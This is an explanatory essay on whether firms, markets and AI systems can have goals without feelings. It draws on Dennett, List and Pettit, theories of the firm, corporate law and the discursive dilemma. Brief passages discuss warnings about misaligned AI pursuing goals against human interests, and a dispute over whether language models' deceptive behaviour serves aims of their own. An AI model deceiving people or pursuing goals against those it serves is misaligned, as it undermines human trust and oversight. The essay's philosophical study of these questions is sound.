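# Corporations and markets as precedents for attributing goals to mindless systems

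## What is being compared, and what is the comparison meant to show?

People often attribute goals to organisations and institutions that have no mind in the ordinary sense. A newspaper reports that a phone maker wants to enter the car business, or that the bond market is demanding spending cuts, and few readers suppose that either feels anything. Economists talk this way when they model firms, and so do courts when they ask what a company intended. Philosophers disagree about whether such talk is literally true. The issue has lately come up in debates about artificial intelligence. Researchers who warn about advanced AI describe systems that pursue goals in conflict with what people want, and critics answer that a program cannot want anything because it feels nothing. The comparison with firms bears on this objection, because people say that firms want profit even though almost no one thinks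 firms feel anything.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, stated the objection plainly in *Robot says*, a 2018 essay in the magazine Aeon. She wrote that robots would not take over society because they "certainly won't want to". According to the essay's subtitle, computers can't have needs, cravings or desires. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes the essay's description of a computer's goals as "empty of feeling".

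*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns that a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, would have needs incompatible with ours and the means to eliminate us. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post about the book on the blog Computational Complexity, the reviewer grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that AI feels anything. On the book's website, under the heading *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, they call consciousness a separate topic that the book does not discuss.

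### Two senses of "want"

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces the fear of AI to the idea of a machine that wants something, rather than one that only knows a lot, and then considers whether a machine can want things. The answer depends on which of two senses of "want" is meant.

To want something in the functional sense is to have it as a goal, meaning that the system's behaviour tends to bring it about despite obstacles and changes in circumstances, whether or not the system feels anything. To want something in the felt sense is to experience a desire for it, as a thirsty person does for water. This requires what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be the system. Humans usually want things in both senses at once, which is presumably why one word covers both. But a person can also want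 something in only one of these senses. Someone who has resolved to file a tax return by Friday will work around a broken printer and a lost receipt without craving a completed tax return, while an ex-smoker may crave a cigarette for years without ever trying to get one.

An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that having a goal does not amount to volition. It says that nobody thinks a printer churning out blank pages is driven to consume all available resources, and that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, does not "want" to win, although people say so. If volition means a felt urge, the article may well be right about both machines. But they differ a good deal in the functional sense, and knowing the goal is useful only in AlphaGo's case. A printer that runs out of paper stops and does nothing to get more, whereas AlphaGo responds to an unexpected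 move by finding another route towards a win.

### List's three conditions

The functional sense is permissive, though. Rainwater finds its way to the sea around a great many obstacles, and we learn nothing by crediting it with a plan. Christian List, a philosopher who with Philip Pettit worked out a theory of groups as agents, sets the bar higher. An intentional agent, as List defines it in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is an entity that meets at least these conditions:

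- It has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs").
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would have things be (its "desires" or "goals").
- It has a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

List gives the example of wanting a cup of tea, believing that there is tea in the kitchen, and going there. He deliberately leaves experience out of his conditions for agency. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he acknowledges that some philosophers think agency requires consciousness, and explains that he prefers "thin" definitions, which leave that question open. A definition alone is unlikely to persuade readers who think consciousness is necessary, so persuading them requires examples.

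A thermostat meets the conditions if they are read generously. On the account Jonathan Bennett sets out in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the thermostat closes its switch because it senses that the room is colder than 65 degrees, has the goal of a room at 65, and believes that a closed switch will warm the room. This account adds little, because a thermostat has only one sensor and one switch, and its wiring already explains what its actions have in common. Bennett contrasts it with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A purely physiological account would reveal nothing that all those episodes share and other behaviour lacks, whereas the goal of getting food unifies them.

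A chess program is a harder case. It records the position, scores possible moves with an objective function (a formula for what counts as good for its side), and moves accordingly. List points out that we can also describe it as a device with a fixed rule that takes each position to a unique next one, without mentioning choice or goals. He concludes that we need not view the program as a choice-making agent. But in a footnote he acknowledges a possible rejoinder, that if we need the objective function to state the rule, we have not really eliminated the goal.

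The case is stronger for a firm. Its accounts and sales forecasts represent its situation, its targets and budgets set out what it aims for, and it hires, buys and sues on the basis of both. List argues that social scientists cannot make sense of what firms do unless they treat the firm itself as the agent, and he thinks this gives a provisional reason to believe that it is one. He therefore rejects the deflationary reading, on which "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for what the managers, directors or shareholders intend. The view that some groups really have beliefs and goals, and are not merely spoken of that way, is called realism about group agency.

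### The intentional stance

List's appeal to explanation goes back to Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who explained why talk of beliefs and desires works on things as different as people and chess computers. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett imagines playing against such a computer and asks how to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and trace the electrical energy through the circuits, which would work in principle but be hopeless in practice. The player could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks down, but by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the player works out the most rational move, given the aims of chess and the information the machine has, and expects the machine to make it.

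*True Believers* (1981) sets out the general procedure. We treat the object as a rational agent and work out which beliefs, then which desires, it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. We then predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. This requires no view about whether the object has experiences. In the 1971 paper, Dennett says we treat chess computers this way independently of any question about their consciousness. He calls the practice "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because all we carry over from the human case is rationality, perception and action. He adds that a player who objects to the practice can refuse to adopt it, but should then expect to lose to the computer.

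One worry about predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires is that the method will apply to everything. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. Lightning is harder to dismiss, because describing it this way was useful. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path, which was good advice about how to protect a water pump. Dennett concedes that the strategy works here too, "at least a little bit".

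In 1971 Dennett left open whether a system has beliefs and goals because we can usefully predict it in this way, or whether the prediction is only a sign that it has them. He defined intentional systems by what an observer can predict, without claiming that they "really" have beliefs. By 1981 he held that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance. He denied that this makes beliefs subjective, because we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. In his example, Martians who could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker from physics alone would still miss something real if they failed to notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

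List disagrees with Dennett here. He treats success from the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. This matters in practice for AI because, on List's view, one could find that a system is easy to predict as an agent and later discover, by examining how it works inside, that it has no states that play the part of beliefs or goals. The earlier description would then have been an as-if attribution, describing the system as though it had a goal because this predicts its behaviour. Dennett leaves much less room for such a discovery. He leaves some because he thinks that only a system with a fairly rich internal organisation could remain predictable as an agent across many kinds of situation.

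### The argument from precedent

With the two senses of "want" apart, the reply to Boden's objection goes as follows.

1. Statements about a firm's goals are informative. Someone who knows that a mining company pursues profit can predict what it will do when the copper price falls better than someone who does not.
2. These statements do not imply that the firm has experiences. A person who says that the company wants to get out of a contract takes nothing back by adding that the company feels no longing to leave.
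3. So a statement about a system's goal can be informative, and in the functional sense true, even if the system has no experience.
4. Statements about the goals of AI systems can use "goal" in the same functional sense.
5. Therefore a lack of experience does not by itself make a goal statement about an AI system false or empty.

The argument works by counterexample. Boden's objection depends on the premise that nothing without feeling can have a goal in any sense that matters, and one clear exception would refute that premise. AI systems therefore don't have to resemble firms in other respects, and people can accept the argument while thinking that "slow AI", a popular description of corporations, is a bad one. The argument also doesn't require realism about group agency. Someone who thinks we only ever speak of firms as if they had goals still grants that speaking this way is informative.

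I think the objector's best move is to narrow the premise. A firm consists of people, who have feelings, and perhaps its goals come from theirs. If so, the firm is no precedent for a machine that has no feeling parts. The chess computer helps answer this objection, since it has no members to get its goal from and its opponents still benefit from keeping that goal in mind. But a chess computer is a much more limited agent than a firm, so combining the two examples does not simply produce one good precedent. Step 4 also has a limit. The precedent of the firm does not support literal claims that an AI system resents its makers or longs to be free, because those are claims about felt states.

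Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open whether any particular AI system has goals. Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, denies that the deceptive behaviour of language models serves any aims of their own. He argues that training produces only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that professes undying love gives only the appearance of romance. He objects to more than the models' lack of consciousness, so the example of firms does not answer him. List, who is friendlier to the idea of artificial agents, notes that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, which counts against its having stable beliefs. He agrees with the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann that the question is largely empirical.

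Having goals also doesn't make a system dangerous. A thermostat's goal, if it has one, threatens nobody. The warnings are about systems that are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals that conflict with what the people affected want, and that are capable enough for the conflict to matter. The warnings also concern situations that nobody has yet observed. Successfully predicting a system from the intentional stance under familiar conditions is weak evidence about what it will do under very different ones. To predict what it will do there, one needs to know why the earlier predictions succeeded, which may mean studying how the system works inside or how its developers trained it.

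The argument also grants the objector's premise that AI systems feel nothing. That premise is disputed. According to Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, many leading experts expect machines to become conscious eventually. If they are right, the premise of Boden's objection would be false, but the functional sense of "goal" would be unaffected.

### Firms, AI systems and markets

The comparison involves three kinds of system, some more alike than others. Pettit (2023) describes an agent as a system that acts to bring about certain goals or purposes, whether fixed or flexible. In a firm, such goals might be found in a board that adopts a target, a budget that commits money to it, and managers who report when the firm falls short. An AI system has no members, but it is a single artefact whose behaviour researchers can test and whose internal states they can try to read.

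A market has no board or design of that sort. Buyers and sellers act for their own reasons, prices move as a result, and nobody decides anything on behalf of the whole. List does not count unorganised collections of people as agents. He says the same even of villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, since they produce an effect together but only the individuals are agents. A market seems a poor candidate by that standard, yet "the market wants lower interest rates" is as common a sentence as any about a firm. Such talk may be useful, as the electrician's remark about lightning was. Or it may only restate what prices have already done, like talk of what Dennett's lectern wants, in which case even step 1 of the argument would fail for markets.

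## What do economists mean when they say that a firm wants profit?

The argument from precedent starts from the claim that statements about a firm's goals are informative. Economics is a good test of this claim because economists make quite detailed forecasts by assuming that a firm pursues profit. But they disagree about what this assumption means, and two of the most cited economists denied that a firm can have an objective.

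### A forecast about a tax

Suppose a firm is the only seller of a product. To sell Q units, it has to set a price of P = 100 − Q, so selling more means charging less. Each unit costs 20 to make. Profit is the margin on each unit times the number of units, or (100 − Q − 20) × Q = 80Q − Q². It stops rising when one more unit would add nothing to it, at 80 − 2Q = 0. A firm that maximises profit therefore makes 40 units, charges 60 for each and earns 40 × 40 = 1,600.

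The government then imposes a tax of 10 on each unit. This raises the effective unit cost to 30, so profit is now 70Q − Q², which is highest at Q = 35. The price rises to 65 and profit falls to 35 × 35 = 1,225. The forecast is therefore that the price will rise by half the tax. Without the calculation, many people would expect the firm to add the whole 10 to its price or to absorb the tax and leave the price alone, but either choice would earn it only 1,200.

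The calculation uses the demand for the product, the unit cost, the tax and the goal. It doesn't use anyone's feelings, so the forecast is the same whether the firm's owner hates the tax or thinks it fair. Without the goal, however, the calculation couldn't forecast this firm's output. After the tax, the firm can make any number of units below 70 and still earn a profit, and demand and costs alone don't determine that it will make 35.

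### Shorthand for what people want

On the simplest reading, "the firm wants profit" is short for what its owners or managers want. This is about right for a bakery run by its owner, but it fits large companies less well because the people in them want different things. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyze this conflict. If an owner-manager who holds all the shares spends 1,000 of the firm's money on a grander office, she gives up 1,000 of her own wealth. If she sells 40 percent of the shares to outsiders and stays on as manager, the same office costs her only 600, so she has reason to buy more such comforts than the outside shareholders would like.

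Managers may also think they answer to people other than shareholders. Mullins and Schoar (2015) surveyed some 800 chief executives in 22 emerging economies. Those in firms with heavy family involvement felt more accountable to employees and banks than to shareholders.

The tax forecast could be correct for all of these firms. But if "the firm wants profit" is really a set of claims about people, it will be true of some people and false of others, and it is hard to say how many would have to want profit for the firm to want it.

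### Friedman's as-if firm

Milton Friedman sidestepped the question in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, written after a long quarrel over what happens when researchers ask businessmen how they set prices. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) dates the quarrel to 1939, when Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen use a rule of thumb based on full costs, rather than comparing the extra cost of a unit with the extra revenue from it, as the theory prescribes.

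Friedman thought that such findings missed the point, because economists claim only that firms behave as if they knew their costs and demand and had calculated the most profitable output. He compared the firm to an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by supposing that he works out the best angles from mathematical formulas, although he would tell us that he just figures it out. Friedman judged a theory by whether its predictions were accurate enough for the purpose and whether a rival theory predicted better. He thought that questioning businessmen was a poor way to test a theory of pricing, much as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long is a poor way to test a theory of longevity.

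Another of Friedman's examples is a tree whose leaves are arranged as if each one sought as much sunlight as it could get, given the position of its neighbours. This hypothesis correctly implies that leaves will usually be denser on the south side, but less so where something shades that side. Friedman preferred the ordinary explanation, that leaves grow where there is sun, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests.

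Friedman's billiard player really is trying to sink the ball, and only the mathematics is pretence, whereas the leaf's goal is pretence too. This difference did not matter to Friedman, but it matters here because saying that a firm behaves as if it maximised profit leaves open which of the two it resembles. That makes Friedman's reading the safest one for a forecaster. It is little help in deciding whether the firm has a goal in the functional sense, since predictive success with leaves would count just as much as predictive success with firms.

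### Survival without intention

Friedman argued that the as-if assumption should work because firms that stray far from profitable behaviour run out of money. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already taken this idea much further. He argued that "maximise profit" cannot guide a manager who does not know the future. Each action has a spread of possible results, and one action may have both the higher average profit and the greater risk of ruin. A manager told to pick the most profitable action would not know which to take.

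Alchian therefore dropped the assumption that firms maximise profit and looked instead at which firms survive. A firm survives if it makes a profit and disappears if it makes losses, whatever anyone intended. It does not need the highest possible profit. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

He illustrates this with travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can say where people will still be driving the next day, even though no traveller chose a road for its petrol. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes, although every driver keeps to the same route.

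The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose that wages rise and every employer truthfully says that he has not adjusted his workforce. The firms that already used less labour per machine now have lower costs, and more of them survive. The average amount of labour per machine therefore falls across the industry, as the textbook predicts. But this forecast is about a population of firms, and it gives little support to the claim that a particular firm wants profit. Alchian also warned against treating survival as evidence of skill. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, and each pair played until the winner of the first toss was no longer ahead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days, by luck alone.

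Alchian accepted that businesspeople have purposes, but he thought they mostly pursue them by trial and error and by copying the visible habits of successful firms, such as a conventional mark-up. The blog Fresh Economic Thinking is blunter about property markets. It treats "a developer wants to do this" as convenient shorthand and argues that the developer's wishes don't matter, because the market selects for whatever makes money.

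Gary Becker showed in 1962 how much one can predict without assuming that anyone has a goal. His main case was the household. If shoppers each have 100 to spend on bread and milk, both priced at 1, and divide the money at random, they buy 50 loaves on average. If the price of bread rises to 2, the most anyone can buy is 50 loaves, and the average falls to 25. Demand falls, as rational choice theory predicts, but only because the same budget buys less bread.

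Becker extended the idea to firms. In the tax example, it can be applied to a great many sellers like the one above, each alone in its own market, who choose their output at random from the range in which they do not lose money. Before the tax, that range runs from 0 to 80 units and average output is 40. After the tax, it runs from 0 to 70 and the average is 35. The average price rises from 60 to 65. These averages match the output and price that a profit-maximising seller would choose, but the match is exact only because the demand curve is a straight line and every output in the range is equally likely.

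Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, use Becker's result against Friedman. They argue that if prediction is the only test, non-rational behaviour is as good an assumption as rationality, and a weaker one. They add that anyone who accepts this must give up the claim that markets are optimal, but not that they are orderly. The random sellers illustrate the difference, since their average profit is only two thirds of what maximisers would earn.

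According to *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009), the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not got rid of rationality, because he took prices as given, and somebody still has to notice unsold bread and mark it down. Becker's argument also covers only constraints that directly change what people can do. Econlib gives the example of a pedestrian who may meet a mugger. If the pedestrian acts at random, the mugger's presence doesn't make him less likely to walk on, because it makes walking on more dangerous but still possible.

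This suggests a way to tell a pursued goal from a constraint. Suppose the government will levy the tax on production and announces it a year ahead. A firm that pursues profit and can store its product will make extra units before the tax begins, while a firm that acts at random will do nothing different that year, because the tax does not yet limit how much it can produce.

### A goal settled by bargaining

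In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March began from the position that individuals have goals but groups of people do not. They also thought that a theory of how organisations decide needs something that plays the part of a goal, and they looked for it in the bargaining within a firm. They treated the firm as a coalition whose members want different things. The sales staff want low prices and a wide range of products, the factory staff want long runs of one product, and the finance staff want less money tied up in stock. Their bargaining produces a set of targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit.

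The targets need not be consistent, because managers attend to them at different times. Each target is a level to reach rather than a quantity to maximise, so managers look for improvements only when results fall short, and they usually look close to where the trouble appeared. In good years the coalition's members receive more than it would take to keep them. Cyert and March called this surplus organisational slack, and the firm can cut it in bad years.

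They tested the approach in a department store by turning the rules a buyer used to set prices into a computer model. The model predicted about 95 percent of a sample of nearly 200 ordinary prices to the penny. That is a good result by Friedman's standard, and it came from a theory in which nobody maximises anything. But a model of one department's rules cannot forecast when the store will change them, while assuming a profit goal at least gives a reason to expect the store to drop a rule that loses money.

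### Where the readings part company

The tax example shows why it matters which reading we choose. Before the tax, every firm in the table charges 60 and sells 40 units, except the last, which averages those figures.

| How the firm decides | Price after the tax | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 65 | 35 | 1,225 |
| Adds a fixed 40 to its unit cost | 70 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Keeps its price while profit is at least 1,200 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
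| Picks at random among outputs that do not lose money (average) | 65 | 35 | about 817 |

Before the tax, an observer who saw only prices could not have told the first three firms apart, and "it wants profit" would have seemed equally true of each. The tax makes them distinguishable. If the third firm's target had been 1,400, the tax would have left it short at every possible price, and Cyert and March would expect it to look for waste. The textbook firm has no waste to find, because a maximiser has already cut its costs as far as possible.

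In the functional sense, the second firm's goal is a margin of 40 on each unit, and its high profit before the tax was a by-product. Observers can discover this only by watching what the firm does when conditions change.

### Jensen and Meckling's objection

Jensen and Meckling thought it was misguided to search for a firm's objective. In their 1976 paper they described most organisations as legal fictions that serve as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. In their view, a firm's behaviour is the balance that results from these individuals' conflicting aims, like the behaviour of a market. They wrote that people rarely mistake the wheat market for a person but often make that mistake with organisations.

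Other works have cited Jensen and Meckling's paper nearly 100,000 times, according to ProMarket (2021). Gindis, in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, reads the definition as a response to American debates of the early and mid-1970s about the social responsibility of business. If there is no firm to have an objective, it makes little sense to ask whether its objective should include the public good. *Against Corporate Contractualism*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes and criticises this inference.

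A firm may be a legal construct and not an individual, but this rules out its having an objective only if individuals alone can have objectives, which is the point in dispute. Jensen and Meckling used "legal fiction" to mean only an artificial construct that allows the law to treat an organisation as an individual. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), later writers stretched this into the claim that the corporation does not exist. List, a realist about group agency, suggests by contrast that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does.

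The objection does not undermine the tax forecast, which requires only that the contracts and the people together produce behaviour that tracks profit. When their behaviour does not track profit, the objection is a better guide than the assumption that the firm wants profit. Suppose a rival offers to buy a company at twice its share price and plans to dismiss the managers. If we knew only that the firm wants profit, we would expect it to welcome the bid. But if we ask what the managers stand to lose, as Jensen and Meckling would, we will expect them to resist it.

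### Do firms maximise profit?

The best evidence suggests that firms roughly maximise profit, and that some miss by a wide margin. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow's *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019) used checkout data from 73 American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains to estimate how sensitive each store's customers were to price. It then compared the prices that would have earned the most with the prices the stores charged. Sensitivity varied a great deal within chains, so a chain maximising profit would have charged more in some neighbourhoods than in others, but most charged nearly the same price everywhere. The paper estimated that this cost the median chain about $16 million a year.

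The theory did much better in comparisons between chains, where differences in average prices were broadly in line with what profit maximisation would predict. People in the industry attributed the uniform prices to managerial inertia and concern for the brand. If shoppers do resent paying more than people across town, the $16 million overstates the loss, because the estimate leaves out the business a chain would lose by annoying them.

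*Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 17 large textile firms in India. All received a month of free diagnosis from a consulting firm. A randomly chosen group of plants then got four more months of help adopting standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and keeping track of stock. Productivity in those plants rose by 17 percent in the first year compared with the control plants. The sample was small and came from one industry, but the random assignment makes it hard to attribute the gain to anything except the practices.

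These firms had been missing out on profit for years. The researchers concluded that the main reason was lack of information, since many owners had not heard of the practices or did not believe they would be profitable. In List's terms, the fault lay in the firms' beliefs more than in their goals, so a failure to maximise profit is not by itself evidence that a firm is not pursuing it. The study also counts against a simple version of Alchian's account, because competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business.

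### What the law requires

People who say that the law compels companies to maximise profit usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1919 decision of the Michigan Supreme Court. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends despite his company's huge surplus, saying that he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop Ford from expanding his factories, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

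American courts have generally followed that second point. Under the business judgment rule, they do not second-guess directors who act in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. If a board raises wages or gives to charity and says that this will help the company in the long run, a court will rarely inquire further. Directors run a greater risk if they openly say they are not pursuing profit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled against Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled the classified-advertising site Craigslist. They had defended a measure against eBay, a minority shareholder, as a way to protect the site's non-commercial culture.

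In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered whether a family-owned chain of craft shops could refuse on religious grounds to pay for certain contraceptives. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that making money is a central objective of for-profit corporations, but that modern corporate law does not require them "to pursue profit at the expense of everything else". He made this remark in support of a ruling on religious freedom, and the states set most American company law, but the remark describes the states' practice fairly.

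The law permits much behaviour that does not maximise profit. The Indian textile owners, for example, broke no law by neglecting their machines. Inferring a firm's goal from its legal duties would therefore be a mistake.

### A goal with a stated range

Friedman insisted that a hypothesis works only under certain conditions, and he thought the important problem was to specify them. For example, the textbook formula for falling bodies, which ignores air resistance, works well for a ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. He applied the same standard to American cigarette companies. He expected that treating them as perfect competitors, firms too small to influence the price, would predict the effect of a permanent cigarette tax fairly well. The same assumption would have failed during the Second World War, when costs rose while the government capped prices. Perfect competitors would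 have cut production, but the companies produced substantially more, presumably because each wanted to keep its market share and the standing of its brand.

The companies' wartime behaviour shows that "they want profit" was too vague to predict what they would do. They may still have been pursuing profit, since a strong brand would pay off after the war. A useful goal statement has to specify which decisions it covers, over what period, and under what conditions it has held up. For the American retail chains, such a statement could be that the pursuit of profit predicts how one chain's prices will compare with another's, but not whether a given chain will charge less for the same yoghurt in a poorer part of town.

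## Can a group have goals that none of its members has?

Cyert and March began from the view that individuals have goals and groups do not. Christian List and Philip Pettit think that some groups do have goals of their own, and that a group can adopt a goal that all its members oppose. Their book *Group Agency* (2011) gives the full theory, which is based on a puzzle about voting that they had analysed about a decade earlier.

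The puzzle shows how directors who vote sincerely and reason well can commit a company to something most of them don't want. This matters to anyone who says that a firm has goals only because the people in it have desires.

### Three directors and a factory

Suppose a company has three directors, Ann, Ben and Carla. They agree that the company should build a new factory if and only if demand for its product will grow and it can afford the construction, but they disagree about the facts.

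| | Will demand grow? | Can the company afford it? | Should it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the board's will not be if it takes a majority vote on every question. Ann and Carla expect demand to grow, Ben and Carla think the company can afford the factory, and only Carla, who believes both, votes to build. The board will therefore hold that demand will grow, that the company can afford the factory, and that the company should not build it, although every director agrees that the first two judgments are enough to justify building.

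Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it. The three judges divide on these questions as the directors do. Legal scholars saw a choice between two ways of counting votes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, concluded more generally that majority votes on connected questions can give a group inconsistent judgments even when every member is consistent. They named this the discursive dilemma, because the group must choose between following its members' views on each question and being consistent.

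Inconsistent majorities are harmless in an opinion poll, but they are a problem for a company because it has to act. A board that held all three majority judgments would have reason both to hire builders and to send them away. Such a company would be hard to credit with a goal in the functional sense, since it would not steadily bring about any outcome.

Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that a board that votes only on what to do, and never on the reasons, will still face the problem later, because earlier decisions have consequences for later ones. For example, a political party's members might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then vote in September on whether to cut other spending. If the party has also ruled out borrowing, its earlier votes commit it to those cuts, but a majority may still vote against them.

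### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit then asked whether some rule other than majority voting would do better. In the factory case, let P be the claim that demand will grow and Q the claim that the company can afford to build. The board has to judge P, Q, "P and Q", and the denial of "P and Q". List and Pettit assume that each member's judgments meet three standards, and they want the group's judgments to meet them too. The judgments must be complete, so that they include each claim or its denial. They must be consistent, so that they never include both. They must also be deductively closed, so that they include any of the four claims that follows from the ones already accepted.

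They place three conditions on the rule that turns the members' judgments into the group's:

- **Universal domain.** The rule has to work for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views meet the three standards.
- **Anonymity.** If members swap views with one another, the result stays the same. The rule may count how many people accept a claim but may not consider who they are.
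- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a claim depends only on what members think of that claim, and it depends on this in the same way for every claim. If a two-thirds majority is enough to accept one claim, it is enough to accept any other.

The theorem states that no rule meeting these conditions always yields group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The factory board shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that two claims with equal numbers of supporters must get the same verdict. In the table, P and Q each have two supporters, and so does the denial of "P and Q" (Ann and Ben). The group must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q" while rejecting each of P and Q, which breaks deductive closure.

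The same reasoning covers every larger board with an odd number of members. Directors can join in pairs, one accepting both premises and the other rejecting both, and the three totals will stay equal. On a board with an even number of members, the members can split evenly on "P and Q". That claim and its denial then have equal support, so the rule must accept both or reject both.

The difficulty therefore also arises under rules that require two thirds or even unanimity. But the theorem is about what a rule can guarantee, not how often the difficulty occurs. Each of the three directors could hold any of four combinations of views about demand and money, which makes 64 possible boards, and majority voting produces the conflict in only six of them.

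A group can also reduce the risk. If its members can line up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no, majority voting gives consistent results, because the member in the middle is always in the majority. The three directors cannot line up this way. Carla would have to stand between Ann and Ben to fit the votes on the premises, but at one end to fit the vote on the factory.

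A group can also leave some questions open. List showed that a group with k questions to settle will reach consistent judgments if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. The factory board has three questions, so it would need the support of more than two thirds of its members, which on a board of three means all of them. The directors don't all agree on any of the questions, so the board would leave all three open.

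Or the group could give one person the power to decide. This gives up anonymity and makes the group's judgments that person's. List and Pettit think many companies use a milder version, in which directors have implicit authority to keep the company's positions consistent, unless the shareholders revolt.

### Letting the premises decide

The remedy that matters most for the theory gives up systematicity, the requirement to treat every question alike. Under a premise-based procedure, the board votes only on whether demand will grow and whether the company can afford to build, and the decision about the factory follows logically from those two votes. Both premises pass, so the company builds the factory, although two of its three directors think it should not. The procedure works for any combination of views and treats every director alike, but it ignores what directors think about the factory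 itself.

A premise-based procedure can even produce a decision that everyone opposes. In an example used by List and Pettit, and by Pettit alone, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. One of the three employees doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the guard would work, and the third doubts that they can bear the loss, so each of them opposes the sacrifice. Yet every premise passes by two votes to one, and the company gives up the pay rise.

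Suppose the company now orders the guard, and when one supplier goes bankrupt it finds another. In the functional sense, it has the goal of installing the guard. But the employee who calls the suppliers is surely trying to get a guard installed too, whatever she thought of the idea. In *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, Roth (2014) asks how a group's intentions figure in the thinking of the people who carry them out, and warns that some natural answers undermine the claim that the group has a mind of its own. If carrying out a decision means adopting its aim, then at least one member has the goal once the work begins. It is safer to claim only that a group can adopt a goal that no member favoured at the time.

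The procedure also requires the group to agree on which questions are the premises, and logic does not settle this. Someone on the factory board could start from the majority judgments that demand will grow and that the company should not build, and infer that it cannot afford to build. Those three judgments are just as consistent. Courts can use legal doctrine to decide what counts as a premise, but a board may have no equivalent.

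Members can also vote strategically. Ann expects demand to grow but doesn't want the factory. If she votes no on demand, only Carla supports that premise, and the board rejects the factory. The board's official view is then that demand will not grow, although two of its three members think it will. An observer who assumed that the board forms its beliefs from the evidence would misread it, and would understand it better by finding out what Ann wanted.

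### How a group depends on its members

None of this requires a group mind independent of the members. Pettit explicitly denies that there is any collective consciousness. List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes supervene on what its members contribute, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless those contributions differ. Even so, the company's view of the factory need not depend on the directors' views of the factory.

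On a second board, Ann and Ben again oppose the factory and Carla again supports it. The only difference is that this Ann does not expect demand to grow. Only Carla now expects growth, so the first premise fails and the company does not build the factory. Each director has the same opinion of the factory as before, but the company reaches the opposite decision. To predict the board's decision, one has to know what the directors think about demand and money.

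In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit state the general point that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot generally be a function of the members' judgments on that proposition alone. It can still depend on the members' judgments on all the propositions taken together. It also depends on the procedure, since the first board would have rejected the factory in a direct vote. But a procedure has force only because the members go along with it, so the members contribute that too.

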